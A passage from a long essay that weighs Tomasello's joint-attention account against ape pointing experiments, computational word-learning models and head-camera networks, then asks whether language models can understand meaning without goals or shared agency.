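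Apes can learn to do well at the task without understanding the gesture. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues trained seven chimpanzees until they responded very accurately to a pointing finger. According to *The linguistic roots of natural pedagogy*, five of the seven fell to chance when the experimenter held her finger further from the box. When she pointed to the right box from a position nearer the wrong one, all seven chose the wrong one. Three-year-old children made no mistakes from the first trial onward. The chimpanzees had probably learned to pick the box closest to the hand. Tomasello discounts most reports of success because the finger was within 10 cm of the target in nearly all of them. In a review he cites, all species of great ape did poorly when the finger was 20 cm or more from the target.

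Dogs, however, are good at following a person's pointing. In *Dogs (Canis familiaris), but Not Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), Understand Imperative Pointing*, Kirchhofer, Zimmermann and colleagues (2012) pointed at an object for dogs and chimpanzees to fetch, and only the dogs succeeded. Hopkins, Russell and colleagues (2013) object in *Are Chimpanzees Really So Poor at Understanding Imperative Pointing?* that it would be extraordinary if apes could follow spoken requests, as Kanzi did, but not pointed ones. The dogs' success raises a further problem for Tomasello. A dog might pass by treating the pointing as an order, without seeing it as an offer of help. An ape that fails may therefore lack something simpler than the ability to recognize such an offer, perhaps a habit of looking to people for directions.

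### Competing for the food

Tomasello and colleagues take apes' greater success when a competitor reaches for the container as evidence that apes use their social skills best in competition. They cite an experiment by Brian Hare and Tomasello (2004), but the competitive version differed in more than the person's motive. According to the review *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (2020), the apes in that version had to open a transparent panel before choosing, and a wrong choice had worse consequences for them. Either difference could have made them watch the person more carefully.

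Apes also cope well with some cooperative tasks. In *Children, chimpanzees, and bonobos adjust the visibility of their actions* (Grueneisen, Duguid and colleagues, 2017), pairs of apes worked from opposite sides of an apparatus, with a barrier that hid each from the other unless they moved. The apes made their actions visible more often when cooperating than when competing, and they did particularly well in the cooperative task. In *Bonobos and chimpanzees exploit helpful but not prohibitive gestures*, MacLean and Hare (2015) found that apes used gestures meant to help them but not gestures that forbade something. In *Prelinguistic human infants and great apes show different communicative strategies*, Gretscher, Tempelmann and colleagues (2017) think the apes' problem is cognitive, since apes have failed to use pointing in competitive situations too.

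These findings suggest that apes do better with a reach than with a pointing finger because a reach requires less inference, as Tomasello holds, and that competition may have little to do with it.

### Getting the chimpanzee's attention

The newest object-choice experiment tested whether chimpanzees fail because they are not paying attention to the person. Melis, Rossano and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged*, suggest that chimpanzees looking for food take little notice of anyone but competitors. The researchers tested nine chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. Each had a key that could open only one of two boxes 150 cm apart. One box held tools that the chimpanzee could use together with a person to get some grapes. An experimenter squatted equally far from both boxes and gave one of three sets of cues in each trial. Each chimpanzee had 12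 trials with each set.

| What the experimenter did | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Pointed, looked at the box, called the chimpanzee's name and made food grunts | 73% |
| Pointed and looked at the box in silence | 53% |
| Looked at the box and made food grunts, without pointing | 46% |

The chimpanzees as a group performed above chance only when given the full set of cues. With it, six of the nine chose correctly at least nine times out of 12. Four of the nine had taken part in the earlier experiment by Kirchhofer and colleagues, in which chimpanzees failed. The arm crossed the experimenter's body and the boxes were far apart, so the chimpanzees could not succeed by choosing the box nearest the hand. The group's score falls between those of infants aged 14 months (64 per cent) and 18 months (77 per cent) in similar experiments.

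This is good evidence that earlier experiments underestimated what chimpanzees can do with a pointing gesture, but weaker evidence that the chimpanzees understood the gesture as help. A chimpanzee that a person has alerted and excited about food might simply go where the arm leads. Melis and colleagues had no control like the one in the infant experiment, in which the adult was only examining her wrist. They also could not tell whether the name or the grunts made the difference, though they suspect that chimpanzees need several cues at once.

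They also note that two-year-olds follow an adult's pointing but choose at random when another two-year-old points. A child can evidently understand pointing and still ignore it, depending on who points, so researchers should be more cautious about interpreting failures to follow it.

### What upbringing explains

Most apes in these experiments grew up in institutions, while the children grew up in families where people often point at things. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, compare these experiments with early intelligence testing in the United States, when psychologists attributed immigrants' low scores to heredity although recent arrivals knew less English. They list nine studies that compared apes with children and reported a human advantage. In all nine, the apes and children differed in their surroundings during the test, relevant experience,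 recruitment and test procedure, and in eight they also differed in age. One study compared 12-month-old infants with apes aged 19 on average, and included only infants who had already been seen pointing.

Another of these studies included two apes that had grown up with people, the orangutan Chantek and the chimpanzee Erika. Leavens separated their scores from those of the other apes and found that the two did about as well as the children.

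Differences in procedure can also look like differences between species. Van der Goot and colleagues put toys less than 2 m from one-year-olds and food 6 m from apes. About half of the infants pointed from where they were, while every ape went up to the food before gesturing. When Leavens and his colleagues put food at distances closer to those used with the infants, about half of 166 chimpanzees signalled from where they were. Tomasello replies that Leavens counted begging, banging on the cage and even spitting as signals, so the result does not show that the chimpanzees pointed. The reply is fair, but it does not justify comparing infants and apes at such different distances.

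Lyn, Russell and Hopkins (2010), in *The Impact of Environment on the Comprehension of Declarative Communication in Apes*, tested how upbringing affects apes' performance on the object-choice task. They compared three groups of chimpanzees and bonobos. Two groups had grown up in what Lyn and colleagues call a sociolinguistically complex environment, and the third had a standard captive upbringing. The first two groups both scored significantly higher than the third, and bonobos did no better than chimpanzees. Lyn and colleagues conclude that apes have the biological capacity to use purely informative communication.

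If all three groups saw the same gestures, Tomasello's objection about closeness cannot explain why two of them did better. But apes that live with people get years of practice at finding food where people point, so they may have learned a useful cue without seeing it as information that somebody wanted them to have. The effect of upbringing is not consistent either. Melis and colleagues report that it made no difference among the 138 chimpanzees given the task by Hopkins, Mulholland and colleagues (2022) in *Neuroanatomical correlates of individual differences in the object choice task in chimpanzees*, though the finger was right beside the target and most of the animals had taken part in many earlier studies. Melis and colleagues' explanation is that living or working with people gets chimpanzees into the habit of attending to them. This would explain why the language-trained apes succeeded,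 and also why the sanctuary chimpanzees did, though they had much less contact with people.

An effect of upbringing is compatible with Tomasello's account, since he also thinks that children need ordinary interaction with people to develop joint attention. But it weakens any argument that uses caged apes to show what apes as a species can do. Tomasello and colleagues answer that apes raised among people become more like humans but "do not turn into humans", so the dispute is now about what these apes still don't do.

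### Whether apes attend jointly

Some of the evidence that apes share attention comes from Tomasello's own work. In *Joint attention and imitative learning in children, chimpanzees, and enculturated chimpanzees*, Carpenter, Tomasello and Savage-Rumbaugh (1995) compared three chimpanzees raised by their mothers, three enculturated chimpanzees (raised in a human-like environment) and six 18-month-old children. An experimenter showed each of them new objects. The enculturated chimpanzees resembled the children more than the mother-reared chimpanzees did, both in joint attention and in using declarative gestures to direct the experimenter's attention to objects. But they looked at the experimenter's face only briefly, as the mother-reared chimpanzees did.

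Tomasello now draws a different conclusion from this evidence. In 2005 he and his colleagues wrote that the children spent far more time in joint attention than the apes. This is hard to reconcile with the original report unless they averaged the two groups of apes. They also thought the apes looked up to check what the adult was doing, while the children looked up to share their interest. In 2022 Tomasello called the criterion used in 1995, looking back and forth between the object and the adult's face, "very weak". An ape may only want to make sure the adult is still there, or that she will let it go on playing.

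He also says that even language-trained apes communicate almost exclusively to request things, which is hard to reconcile with the declarative gestures reported in 1995. His evidence includes a later study of three young human-raised chimpanzees, which Tomasello and Carpenter found very similar to infants in following gaze. In extensive observation, the chimpanzees never held up an object to show it or pointed declaratively, even when the experimenters tried to elicit this. Unlike one-year-olds, they also did not use their shared experience with a person to work out what she was looking at.

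Wouter Wolf and Tomasello looked for an effect of joint attention that does not depend on interpreting a glance. In their first experiment, chimpanzees and bonobos stayed closer to a partner after watching the same video than after watching different ones. Watching together mattered to them, but this does not show that they knew they were watching together. In a second experiment, the human partner looked at the ape or child either just as the video came on or only after it had ended. The early look was a sign that the partner knew they were both watching. Children came closer to the partner after the early look, but the chimpanzees stayed at the same distance either way.

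This experiment tests Tomasello's definition directly, because its conditions differ only in whether the subject and partner each know that the other is watching. However, it used only one kind of look from one kind of partner, and a look from a human may mean less to a chimpanzee than to a child. The chimpanzees' indifference is evidence that they do not share attention with people in this way, but we can infer little from it about what they share with one another.

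### Bonobos that pointed for an ignorant partner

An ape can also adjust a request to what its partner knows. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested three male bonobos, Nyota, Teco and 43-year-old Kanzi. Each sat across a table from an experimenter, with three upturned cups between them. A second experimenter hid food under one cup while the bonobo watched. If the first experimenter found the food, the bonobo got it.

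In practice sessions, the bonobos learned that the experimenter would reveal the food unprompted if he had seen where it was. In the test, he sat behind a barrier while his colleague hid the food. The barrier had a window in the knowledge condition but not in the ignorance condition. Once the barrier was gone, he spent ten seconds in both conditions looking over the cups and asking aloud where the food was, so his behaviour gave no clue to what he knew. Each bonobo had 24 trials in each condition, mixed with more practice trials.

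The odds that a bonobo would point were about three and a half times as high in the ignorance condition. This estimate is imprecise because there were only three animals, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 8. The bonobos also pointed sooner when the experimenter was ignorant, and they picked the right cup more often than expected by chance in both conditions. In a further test, Nyota pointed more for an ignorant experimenter than for an empty place, so he was not just reaching for the food.

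Townrow and Krupenye conclude that bonobos can represent another's ignorance "in some form" and communicate accordingly. They leave open whether the bonobos wanted to change what the experimenter knew or only what he did.

Two published letters question even the claim about ignorance. In *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, Tauzin (2025) suggests that rewards could explain the result. The bonobos had learned in practice trials that they did not need to point, and the knowledge trials were almost identical to those. In the ignorance trials, a bonobo that did not point got the food only a third of the time. Townrow and Krupenye had found no evidence of learning during the test, which counts against the idea that the bonobos discovered this difference then. That finding does not rule out Tauzin's other suggestion, that the bonobos already had a habit of pointing for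 people and dropped it only where practice had made it unnecessary.

Tauzin contrasts this experiment with his own, in which apes and infants had to change how they pointed without any practice. In *Context-sensitive adjustment of pointing in great apes* (2020), Tauzin, Bohn and colleagues found that apes could adjust their pointing to the layout of the objects. In a later experiment, infants gave more relevant information to a partner who was ignorant or mistaken, but apes did not. Townrow and Krupenye attribute the apes' failure to the set-up, since their own bonobos were skilled at pointing and had learned that the experimenter was trying to help. Practice makes it more likely that an ape is pointing out of habit, but an ape without practice may not realise that the person is trying to help.

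In the other letter, *Informing does not require attributing ignorance* (2025), Royka and Santos imagine a prisoner chained in a dungeon with the key outside the window. When a stranger walks past, the prisoner would bang on the glass and point at the key without any idea of what the stranger knows. Similarly, a bonobo that knew when the experimenter had seen the food could stay quiet on those trials and point on all the others, without thinking of him as ignorant. Royka and Santos propose testing whether bonobos expect an ignorant person to look for information, or are surprised when he finds food in one of 50 places on the first try. In their *Reply to Royka and Santos* (2025), Townrow and Krupenye prefer their own interpretation, partly because apes seem to track others' false beliefs in other experiments, but they agree that their experiment alone cannot rule out Royka and Santos's interpretation,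 and they endorse the proposed tests.

### Informing and sharing without a reward

The critics' explanations matter less for Tomasello's claim about informing, because the bonobos were pointing at food they would eat, whereas the infants had pointed out an object that only the adult needed. In a closer test for apes, researchers would hide something that only the experimenter wanted and vary whether he had seen where it was.

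Experiments on chimpanzee teamwork may support Tomasello's account. He describes one by Bullinger and colleagues in which a chimpanzee could help its partner get food for them both, either by handing over a tool or by indicating where one was hidden. The chimpanzees readily handed over tools, but none reliably indicated the hiding place. They were willing to help and had something to gain, so neither selfishness nor a lack of reward explains why they didn't reliably indicate it.

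In a similar experiment by Melis and Tomasello, one chimpanzee could see which of two boxes held the tools, and the other had to open one. The first often stood near the right box but never gestured at it, and pairs learned to use this cue only after many trials. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* (2023), a review critical of Tomasello's theory, treats an experiment like this as a success because the chimpanzees developed a way to communicate that solved the problem. The first chimpanzee's position did convey the location, but it may have been waiting beside the box it wanted opened and not trying to inform its partner.

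The most serious evidence against Tomasello's claim about informing comes from wild chimpanzees. In 2012 Catherine Crockford and colleagues reported that chimpanzees gave more warning calls about a snake when groupmates nearby did not know about it. The caller already knew where the snake was, so it had no obvious need of the warning. Townrow and Krupenye caution that the callers might instead have been alarmed or responding to how the others behaved. If Crockford's interpretation holds, chimpanzees do inform one another about danger, and the remaining question is why they inform one another about so little else.

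Tomasello's claim about sharing is better supported. Infants care whether an adult has understood them even after they get what they asked for. In one experiment, an adult gave infants the toy horse they had requested but said they must have wanted the cow, and the infants quite often repeated the request. Halina and colleagues ran a roughly equivalent test with apes. When an ape pointed to food, a person either looked at the food and did nothing, or looked at the wrong object. The apes responded the same way to both, as if being misunderstood were no different from being refused.

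MacLean and Hare, however, mention reports that wild bonobos, and bonobos used to people, occasionally make declarative gestures. Heidi Lyn's comparison of apes and children also reported declaratives from language-trained apes, but Tomasello thinks these apes were only naming things they associated with the situation. Such cases make it risky to say that no ape ever shares an interest, but they do not make it likely that apes do so often, or that they would go to any trouble over it, as infants do before they can talk.

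The claim that has held up best is therefore that apes differ from humans in what they want to communicate about and how readily they do it. The claim that apes cannot understand an offer of help has weakened. Since the wish to share is mainly a condition for acquiring language, apes' lack of it is poor evidence that a different kind of learner would need it to understand words.

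## Computer models of word learning with and without a shared focus

Nobody can raise a child without joint attention to see whether she learns to talk, but a researcher can write a program that has no means of representing other minds and test which words it learns. If it learns some, the ability to represent other minds is not strictly necessary for learning those words.

Such a success does not prove that children learn the same way. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, who turn Tomasello's ideas into test environments for artificial agents in *The SocialAI school* (2024), illustrate this with driving. People drive by keeping track of several moving objects at once, but a self-driving car might manage without this ability. Similarly, a machine might play Pictionary without the reasoning about other people's intentions that human players use.

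### Learning across situations

Suppose a learner hears two words while two things are in view, and nobody looks or points at either. This happens three times.

| Scene | Things in view | Words heard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A cup and a spoon | "spoon", "cup" |
| 2 | A cup and a shoe | "cup", "shoe" |
| 3 | A spoon and a shoe | "spoon", "shoe" |

The learner can't work out from any single scene which word goes with which thing. But she has heard "cup" twice, and a cup was in view both times, while the spoon and the shoe were each there only once, so she can match the word to the cup. She can match "spoon" and "shoe" by the same count. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning. It takes memory and something like counting, but the learner doesn't have to consider what the speaker meant, or even that there was a speaker.

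Smith and Yu (2008), in *Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics*, tested whether infants can do this. They taught six made-up words, such as "manu" and "colat", to 28 infants aged 12 months and 27 aged 14 months. Each infant sat on her mother's lap in front of a screen that showed two coloured shapes for four seconds at a time, while a loudspeaker played two of the words. The mothers kept their eyes shut so that they could not give hints. Each word played ten times, always with its shape on the screen, while the other shape varied. After less than four minutes of training, the infants heard one word at a time and saw two shapes. Of the 55 infants, 46 looked longer, on average, at the right shape.

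The infants had no one to share attention with, so they did not need joint attention at the moment of learning. But most infants can already share attention at 12 months, so the experiment does not show what a child who never had this ability could learn. Looking longer at a shape is also only modest evidence that an infant knows its name. Smith and Yu accept that the infants may only have associated each name more strongly with the right shape than with the wrong ones.

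Having many words and objects around, as in a real home, does not necessarily prevent this kind of learning. In related experiments, adults learned more pairs from a set of 18 words than from a set of 9, because each extra word gave them more evidence against accidental pairings. Researchers have since used the method extensively with different kinds of learners, as Roembke, Simonetti and colleagues (2023) describe in *What have we learned from 15 years of research*. People also often talk about things that are not there and use many words that don't name anything, which is a harder problem for a learner who only counts how often words and objects occur together.

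### Inferring what the speaker refers to

Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Using Speakers' Referential Intentions to Model Early Cross-Situational Word Learning*, describe learning words as a chicken-and-egg problem. A child who knew what her mother was talking about could easily work out what the words mean, and if she knew the words she could often tell what her mother was talking about. Their model works on both problems at once. It looks for the lexicon, or list of word-object pairs, that best explains a record of what people said and what was in view:

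P(L | C) ∝ P(L) × ∏ₛ Σ_I P(Wₛ | I, L)

L is a possible lexicon, C is the whole record, and Wₛ is the words spoken in situation s. The sum runs over every set I of visible objects that the speaker might have been referring to, including the empty set. P(L) is higher for shorter lexicons. In the model, speakers use some words to refer to an object and others, such as "on" or "put", for other purposes.

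Frank and colleagues tested the model on two ten-minute videos of mothers playing with infants who could not yet speak, and compared it with several models that only measure how strongly words and objects are associated. In its best lexicon, 67 per cent of the pairs were correct, compared with 15 per cent for the best of the other models. But it found only 47 per cent of all the correct pairs, and one of the association models found just as many, so its advantage was in avoiding false pairs. It could leave out words that had no consistent referent, and could treat a mother's speech as not being about anything in view. It still made mistakes, such as pairing "bottle" with a toy bear and "laugh" with a cow.

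The model clearly benefits from assuming that speakers refer to things, but this assumption is much weaker than what Tomasello has in mind. An "intention" in this model is just a set of objects. The speaker doesn't intend the hearer to recognise anything, and the hearer shares nothing with her. The model also cannot find out what a speaker is looking at. To reproduce Baldwin's experiment, in which toddlers learned the name of the toy that the adult was looking at, Frank and colleagues had to tell the model which toy she meant, so its success is, as they say themselves, unsurprising. In *A Bayesian Framework for Cross-Situational Word-Learning*, the same team extended a model of this kind so that it also learned which social cues reveal what a speaker is referring to.

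A learner can also use social cues, such as a speaker's gaze, without any notion of intention. *The Scope of Usage-Based Theory* mentions a model by Yu and Ballard that learned words better when it had social information. Frank and colleagues criticize such models for treating gaze as a spotlight that makes an object stand out, whereas they treat it as evidence about what the speaker has in mind. The same disagreement exists between lean and rich interpretations of infants, and better vocabulary scores alone do not settle it.

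If an adult puts a toy bird and an unfamiliar object in front of a child and asks for "the dax", the child usually hands over the unfamiliar object. This looks social, since the child may be reasoning that the adult would have said "bird" to ask for the bird. The model makes the same choice without a built-in rule for it, but so do many of the association models. The child's choice is therefore poor evidence that she is thinking about the speaker.

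Another result distinguishes the models better. Infants who hear two different names while toys emerge one at a time from behind a screen seem to expect two toys there, but those who hear one name twice seem to expect one. The model by Frank and colleagues reproduces this pattern because two names are more likely if there are two things to refer to. Frank and colleagues know of no association model that does so.

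### A network that learned from one child's camera

These models received a list of the objects in view, which a child has to work out for herself. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave a neural network data closer to what a child sees and hears. A child had worn a head camera for a few hours at a time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of this video, about 1 per cent of the child's waking life in that period, with transcripts of what adults said to the child, for a total of 600,000 frames and 37,500 utterances.

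One part of the network turns a frame into a vector, and another turns an utterance into a vector of the same length. Training moves the two vectors closer together if the frame and the utterance come from the same moment, and further apart otherwise. The method is a form of cross-situational learning in which the network must also learn what the objects are. To test a word, the researchers gave the network the word and four frames, and took the frame with the closest vector as its answer. They tested 22 words this way, including "ball", "car" and "stairs".

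| Learner | Correct answers (chance is 25%) |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the child's video | 61.6% |
| Same network, with utterances shuffled among the frames | 26.7% |
| Same network, with the part that processes images left untrained | 38.0% |
| CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned web images | 66.7% |

The network came close to CLIP, which was trained on far more data. It did worse on pictures of a single object against a white background, like those psychologists show infants. On these trials, which covered 64 words, it chose correctly 34.7 per cent of the time, while CLIP was almost perfect. So the network had learned something about what many words refer to, but mostly as those things looked in one child's home. Vong and colleagues do not claim that it learned how word meanings connect to beliefs and intentions.

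The network wrongly associated the word "hand" with sand, because adults mentioned the child's hand mainly when the child was playing with sand. A child who could tell what her mother was looking at would have had a good chance of avoiding this mistake.

### The joint attention already in the video

The network had no partner whose gaze it could follow, but the people in the video did. The camera pointed roughly where the child was facing, and the adults were talking to the child. According to Kennington, caregivers usually name what a child is holding and looking at. Vong and colleagues accept that their network's success rests partly on the child's "actions, attention, and social engagement". The result with shuffled utterances supports this. The network still had all the frames and words, but it learned practically nothing once the words were no longer paired with frames from the same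 moments.

Vong and colleagues did not measure how much of the video shows joint attention. The nearest measurement comes from other families. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, analysed 325 hours of video from head cameras on 19 children aged 5 to 36 months. They used CLIP to score how well each utterance matched what the child could see, and checked the scores against people's judgements. Sentences like "There's your green chair" scored highly, unlike a remark about seeing cows back in Ohio. On average, only 12.64 per cent of utterances were a close match, though the figure was about 8 per cent in some families and about 16 in others.

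The true share may be higher, because people could match some utterances and frames that CLIP scored low, and the automatic transcripts got about a third of the words wrong. But a match is not the same as joint attention. A mother may name a chair that happens to be in view while her child looks at the cat, and the two can share attention to a picture of a cow while talking about Ohio.

Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, repeated the experiment with automatic transcripts and about 500 hours of video from three children, including the child from the original experiment. They trained a separate network on each child's video and tested it on 41 words. The best networks got 51, 49 and 43 per cent right. After watching some of the videos, they suspected that the third network did worse because that child's parents often talked about things unrelated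 to what was in view.

That would fit the idea that a network depends on adults who talk about what the child sees, but their figures offer little support for it. In the videos they held back to monitor training, about 10 per cent of utterances closely matched the picture for both the second and third children, yet the second child's network did nearly as well as the first child's. These videos are only a small part of the data, so they do not rule the explanation out.

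### Learning in the order a child lives

The networks of 2024 and 2025 could go through the same video many times in random order, up to 400 times in the original experiment. Bowers (2025) argues that this makes them uninformative about how children learn. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, tried to answer this criticism by presenting the first child's video once, from beginning to end. With the original method, the network then got 27.5 per cent right, barely better than guessing, compared with 57.3 per cent on the same test after shuffled, repeated training. Their own method reached 43.4 per cent. It divides the video into events of about three minutes, teaches the network that frames from one event belong together, and mixes stored material with new.

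Although the network goes through the video only once, it has a very good memory because it can store 60 per cent of the frames. When Jiang and colleagues cut the store to 12 per cent, accuracy fell to about 38 per cent, hardly better than a simpler method that also replayed old material. Children remember things, but they have no such recording. The experiment is fair evidence that a network can learn some words from experience in its natural order, and weaker evidence that it can do so with a memory like a child's.

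Other researchers have added assumptions about objects. The method in *Objects Before Words* (2026) picks out likely objects, follows them through a short stretch of video around each utterance, and lets the network match the utterance to any of them, because adults often name a thing a little before or after it comes into view. This improved accuracy by only 2.6 percentage points over the original network, and the added assumption does not involve other minds.

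The psychologist Caroline Rowland sees a more basic difference between children and machines. In the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025), she explains that children seek out experiences and adapt to them, for instance by crawling towards a toy or pointing at it, while AI systems mostly process text passively. The institute estimates that a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. That comparison does not apply to the head-camera network, which learned from only about 225,000 words, far fewer than a child hears in a year, but Rowland's point about activity does. If a child points at a ball and an adult says "ball", the child has produced a good example by pointing, while the network simply receives it.

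### What a common object does for two minds

Taniguchi and colleagues explain in mathematical terms why it helps for two individuals to attend to the same thing. Each simulated agent makes its own observation of an object, such as an image from its own angle, and forms an internal state from it. Neither can inspect the other's state. If the observations come from one object, the probability that the agents are in states zᵢ and zⱼ together is

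p(zᵢ, zⱼ) = ∫ P(ξ) rᵢ(zᵢ | ξ) rⱼ(zⱼ | ξ) dξ

Here ξ is the object, P(ξ) is how common it is, and r is the probability that an object puts an agent in a given state. Adding up over all possible objects leaves a link between the two states, and its strength is

V(zᵢ, zⱼ) = log [ p(zᵢ, zⱼ) / (p(zᵢ) p(zⱼ)) ]

Suppose that the only objects are apples and balls, and that they are equally common. Each agent has one state that an apple causes 90 per cent of the time and a ball 10 per cent of the time, and another with these figures reversed. If the agents look at separate objects, both will be in the apple state 25 per cent of the time. If they look at the same object, both will be in the apple state 41 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1). V for this pair of states is then log(0.41/0.25), or about 0.5. If one agent is in the apple state and the other is in the ball state, V is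 about −1. So when the agents look at the same object, each one's state is evidence about the other's, even though they have exchanged no signals.

Free energy, a term from neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of perception, is here a score that is lower when an agent predicts its observations well without departing far from its expectations. Taniguchi and colleagues add the two agents' scores and subtract the expected value of V, so pairs of states that fit a common object get a lower, better total. If objects come in categories, a category label can account for much of the link between the states, which makes it a candidate for a shared word.

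The agents settle on labels in a naming game. One proposes a label for an object based on its own internal state, and the other accepts or rejects it depending on how well the label fits its own state. They exchange only labels, never images or internal states. In one experiment, two agents named ten objects that they saw from different camera angles. They agreed on labels more often, and grouped the objects more accurately, than agents that accepted every proposal or did not communicate. The researchers tested them on the same views they had trained on, so the experiment does not show that the labels would extend to new objects.

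In this model, joint attention means only that both agents observe the same object. Taniguchi and colleagues assume this common object and, as they acknowledge, leave mutual awareness and communicative intentions unexplained. The formula would apply to two strangers watching the same crane. It also describes the head-camera data, in which something in the room often influences both the video frame and the adult's words. Shuffling the utterances breaks that link, so the network learned nothing from the shuffled data.

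### Who matched the words to the things

All these learners linked words to things without a capacity for joint attention, or without using it. They differ in who arranged for a word and its object to appear together.

| Learner | What tied words to things | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Infants in front of Smith and Yu's screen | Every word played while its shape was on show | The experimenters |
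| Frank and colleagues' model | Mothers often named toys that were in view | The mothers, while the researchers built in the assumption that speakers refer to things |
| Head-camera networks | Adults often talked about what the child was facing | The adults and the child |
| Taniguchi and colleagues' agents | Both agents observed the same object | The researchers |

The results in the first and last rows do not depend on joint attention by anyone. A machine that played a word whenever a certain object appeared could have taught the infants just as well. In ordinary life, as with the mothers and children, words and things occur together as often as they do partly because people notice what others are attending to and talk about it. The head-camera networks learned from examples that families had produced in this way. Their success is therefore strong evidence that a learner can pick up what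 many words refer to without joint attention of its own, but it is not evidence that families could supply such good examples without joint attention.

Kennington's claim that joint attention is necessary for children's first words still stands for children, but it does not hold for every learner, at least if understanding a word means being able to pick out what it refers to. One might defend the broader claim by requiring only that either the learner or the teacher attend to what the other attends to. But joint attention would then be a common source of good examples, not something the learner must have.

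Learning an existing language is also easier than inventing one. Fernando, Banarse and Osindero of Google DeepMind note in *Wanting to be Understood* (2025) that a model like ChatGPT would not reinvent language if it had never been given any. They suggest that it may be said to understand language, but not to want to be understood so much that it would invent a language.

They looked for the source of that wish in a simulation where two agents move along a circular line. Each agent feels a signal whenever it crosses the other agent, a "shadow" that follows the other agent at a fixed distance, or a stationary object. Only a meeting between the two agents gives both a signal. Agents rewarded only for curiosity did not prefer each other's company, but agents rewarded for imitating and being imitated, or for influencing and being influenced, did.

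The researchers had to add the social motive as a reward because it did not develop out of curiosity. The simulation is very simple and deliberately includes no third thing for both agents to attend to together, so it concerns early exchanges between parent and baby more than joint attention. But it supports a part of Tomasello's account that the word-learning models don't address, that the wish to engage with others may need its own explanation.

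Language models draw on other people's shared focus on a far larger scale. The people who wrote their training text had learned words with others, and those who wrote the captions had looked at the pictures and chosen what a reader would want to know. A model could learn from this material which words go with which things, and much about how people direct one another's attention. The head-camera network doesn't show whether a language model can direct a partner's attention itself, because that network never had to make anyone understand it.

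## Arguments about whether meaning requires shared intentionality

A network can learn which things many words go with and still lack something that understanding requires. Critics have suggested that language models lack goals of their own, intentions to communicate, or a history of contact with the things their words are about. Each suggestion leads to an argument that the models do not understand. These arguments are about what understanding is, so they could still hold even if some learners can learn words without joint attention. They also concern different senses of understanding, and a model might understand in one sense but not another.

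### The argument from agency

Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, suggests that people who want to make AI more human-like could learn from how agents evolved. In his view, humans' animal ancestors evolved a series of distinct kinds of agency, each more complex than the last. Humans then began to form shared agencies, which they coordinate through language.

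Tomasello explained what he means by an agent in an interview on the podcast Mindscape. All squirrels store nuts because they evolved to do so, but evolution cannot determine where a particular squirrel hides each nut, so she has to look around and decide. An agent in this sense works by a loop of goal, action and perception that Tomasello takes from control theory. A traffic light on a timer does not work this way, but his eleven-year-old daughter suggested that a more intelligent one would have a camera and turn green for the longest line of cars.

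In *The Evolution of Agency*, Tomasello names four kinds of agency. The last column below also draws on the interview and on *Evolutionary foundations of social identity*, which describes great apes' abilities and defines shared agency.

| Kind of agency | Where it arose | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Early vertebrates | Pursue a goal and notice whether it has reached it |
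| Intentional | Early mammals | Plan, consider several actions before taking one, and learn from the result |
| Rational | Early apes | Reason about causes and keep track of how sure it is |
| Shared | Early humans | Form a joint goal with a partner, with each regulating what the other does |

This ranking suggests an argument about understanding:

1. To understand what people mean by their words, a being must be capable of shared agency.
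2. Only a being with goals of its own is capable of shared agency.
3. Language models have no goals of their own.
4. Therefore language models do not understand what people mean by their words.

Several researchers accept that models have no goals. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) recommends viewing large models primarily as a technology that lets people use information others have accumulated, instead of as intelligent agents. *LLMs don't know anything*, by Goddu, Noë and Thompson, objects to a proposal that language models have "instrumental knowledge", partly because the proposal treats them as agents rather than as models.

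This is a reasonable description of a network that only continues text, but it fits an agent less well. Mythos 5's genomics research lasted more than a week, and nobody could have written out its steps beforehand. Kennington defines intention as "choice with commitment". Someone who intends to do something looks for a way to do it, avoids taking on conflicting intentions, and tracks whether her attempts are succeeding. It is hard to explain a week of research without something that does these things, although the software around the network may do some of them, for instance by storing notes that the model rereads later.

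The philosopher Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, accepts that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes. But he argues that people impose these purposes from outside, whereas living things have purposes of their own. He thinks an AI system's purposes are imposed even when it starts to pursue goals its makers did not want. He allows that nonliving things could have their own purposes, and he sees tiny hints that AI systems could develop in that direction.

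More things have goals on Tomasello's control-system account than on Shea's. On the podcast, Tomasello said that a thermostat has a goal even though he sets it to 72 degrees. He also guessed that bacteria probably have no goals, which is hard to reconcile with the thermostat having one. In the thermostat's sense of "goal", Mythos 5 clearly had one during its week of research, and the claim that models have no goals is false. If goals are purposes in Shea's sense, the claim may be true, but then we need a reason to think that understanding requires such purposes. Chimpanzees have purposes of their own and, on Tomasello's account, still do not understand a pointing finger as an offer of help. Having purposes of one's own is therefore not enough for this kind of understanding, and it isn't obvious that it is necessary.

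In *Representation and Agency*, Shea also distinguishes two ways of deciding whether a system is an agent. One looks only for a pattern of behaviour that fits having goals and choosing means to them. The other requires real internal representations of certain kinds, and Shea thinks it should also require some unity of purpose. The genomics project is good evidence of agency by the first standard but weaker evidence by the second, because a report of what a system did does not show what went on inside it. It is also unclear how unity of purpose applies to language models, since the same network may be helping a landlord draft a contract while it helps his tenant contest it. The network as a whole then has no single purpose, though each run may have one.

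Shared agency requires more than individual agency. In a joint activity each partner regulates the other, whereas people steered Mythos 5 by giving it high-level input. A model would also be steering its supervisors if it noticed that they had drifted from the question they had agreed on and brought them back to it. A long project does not by itself show that a model can do this.

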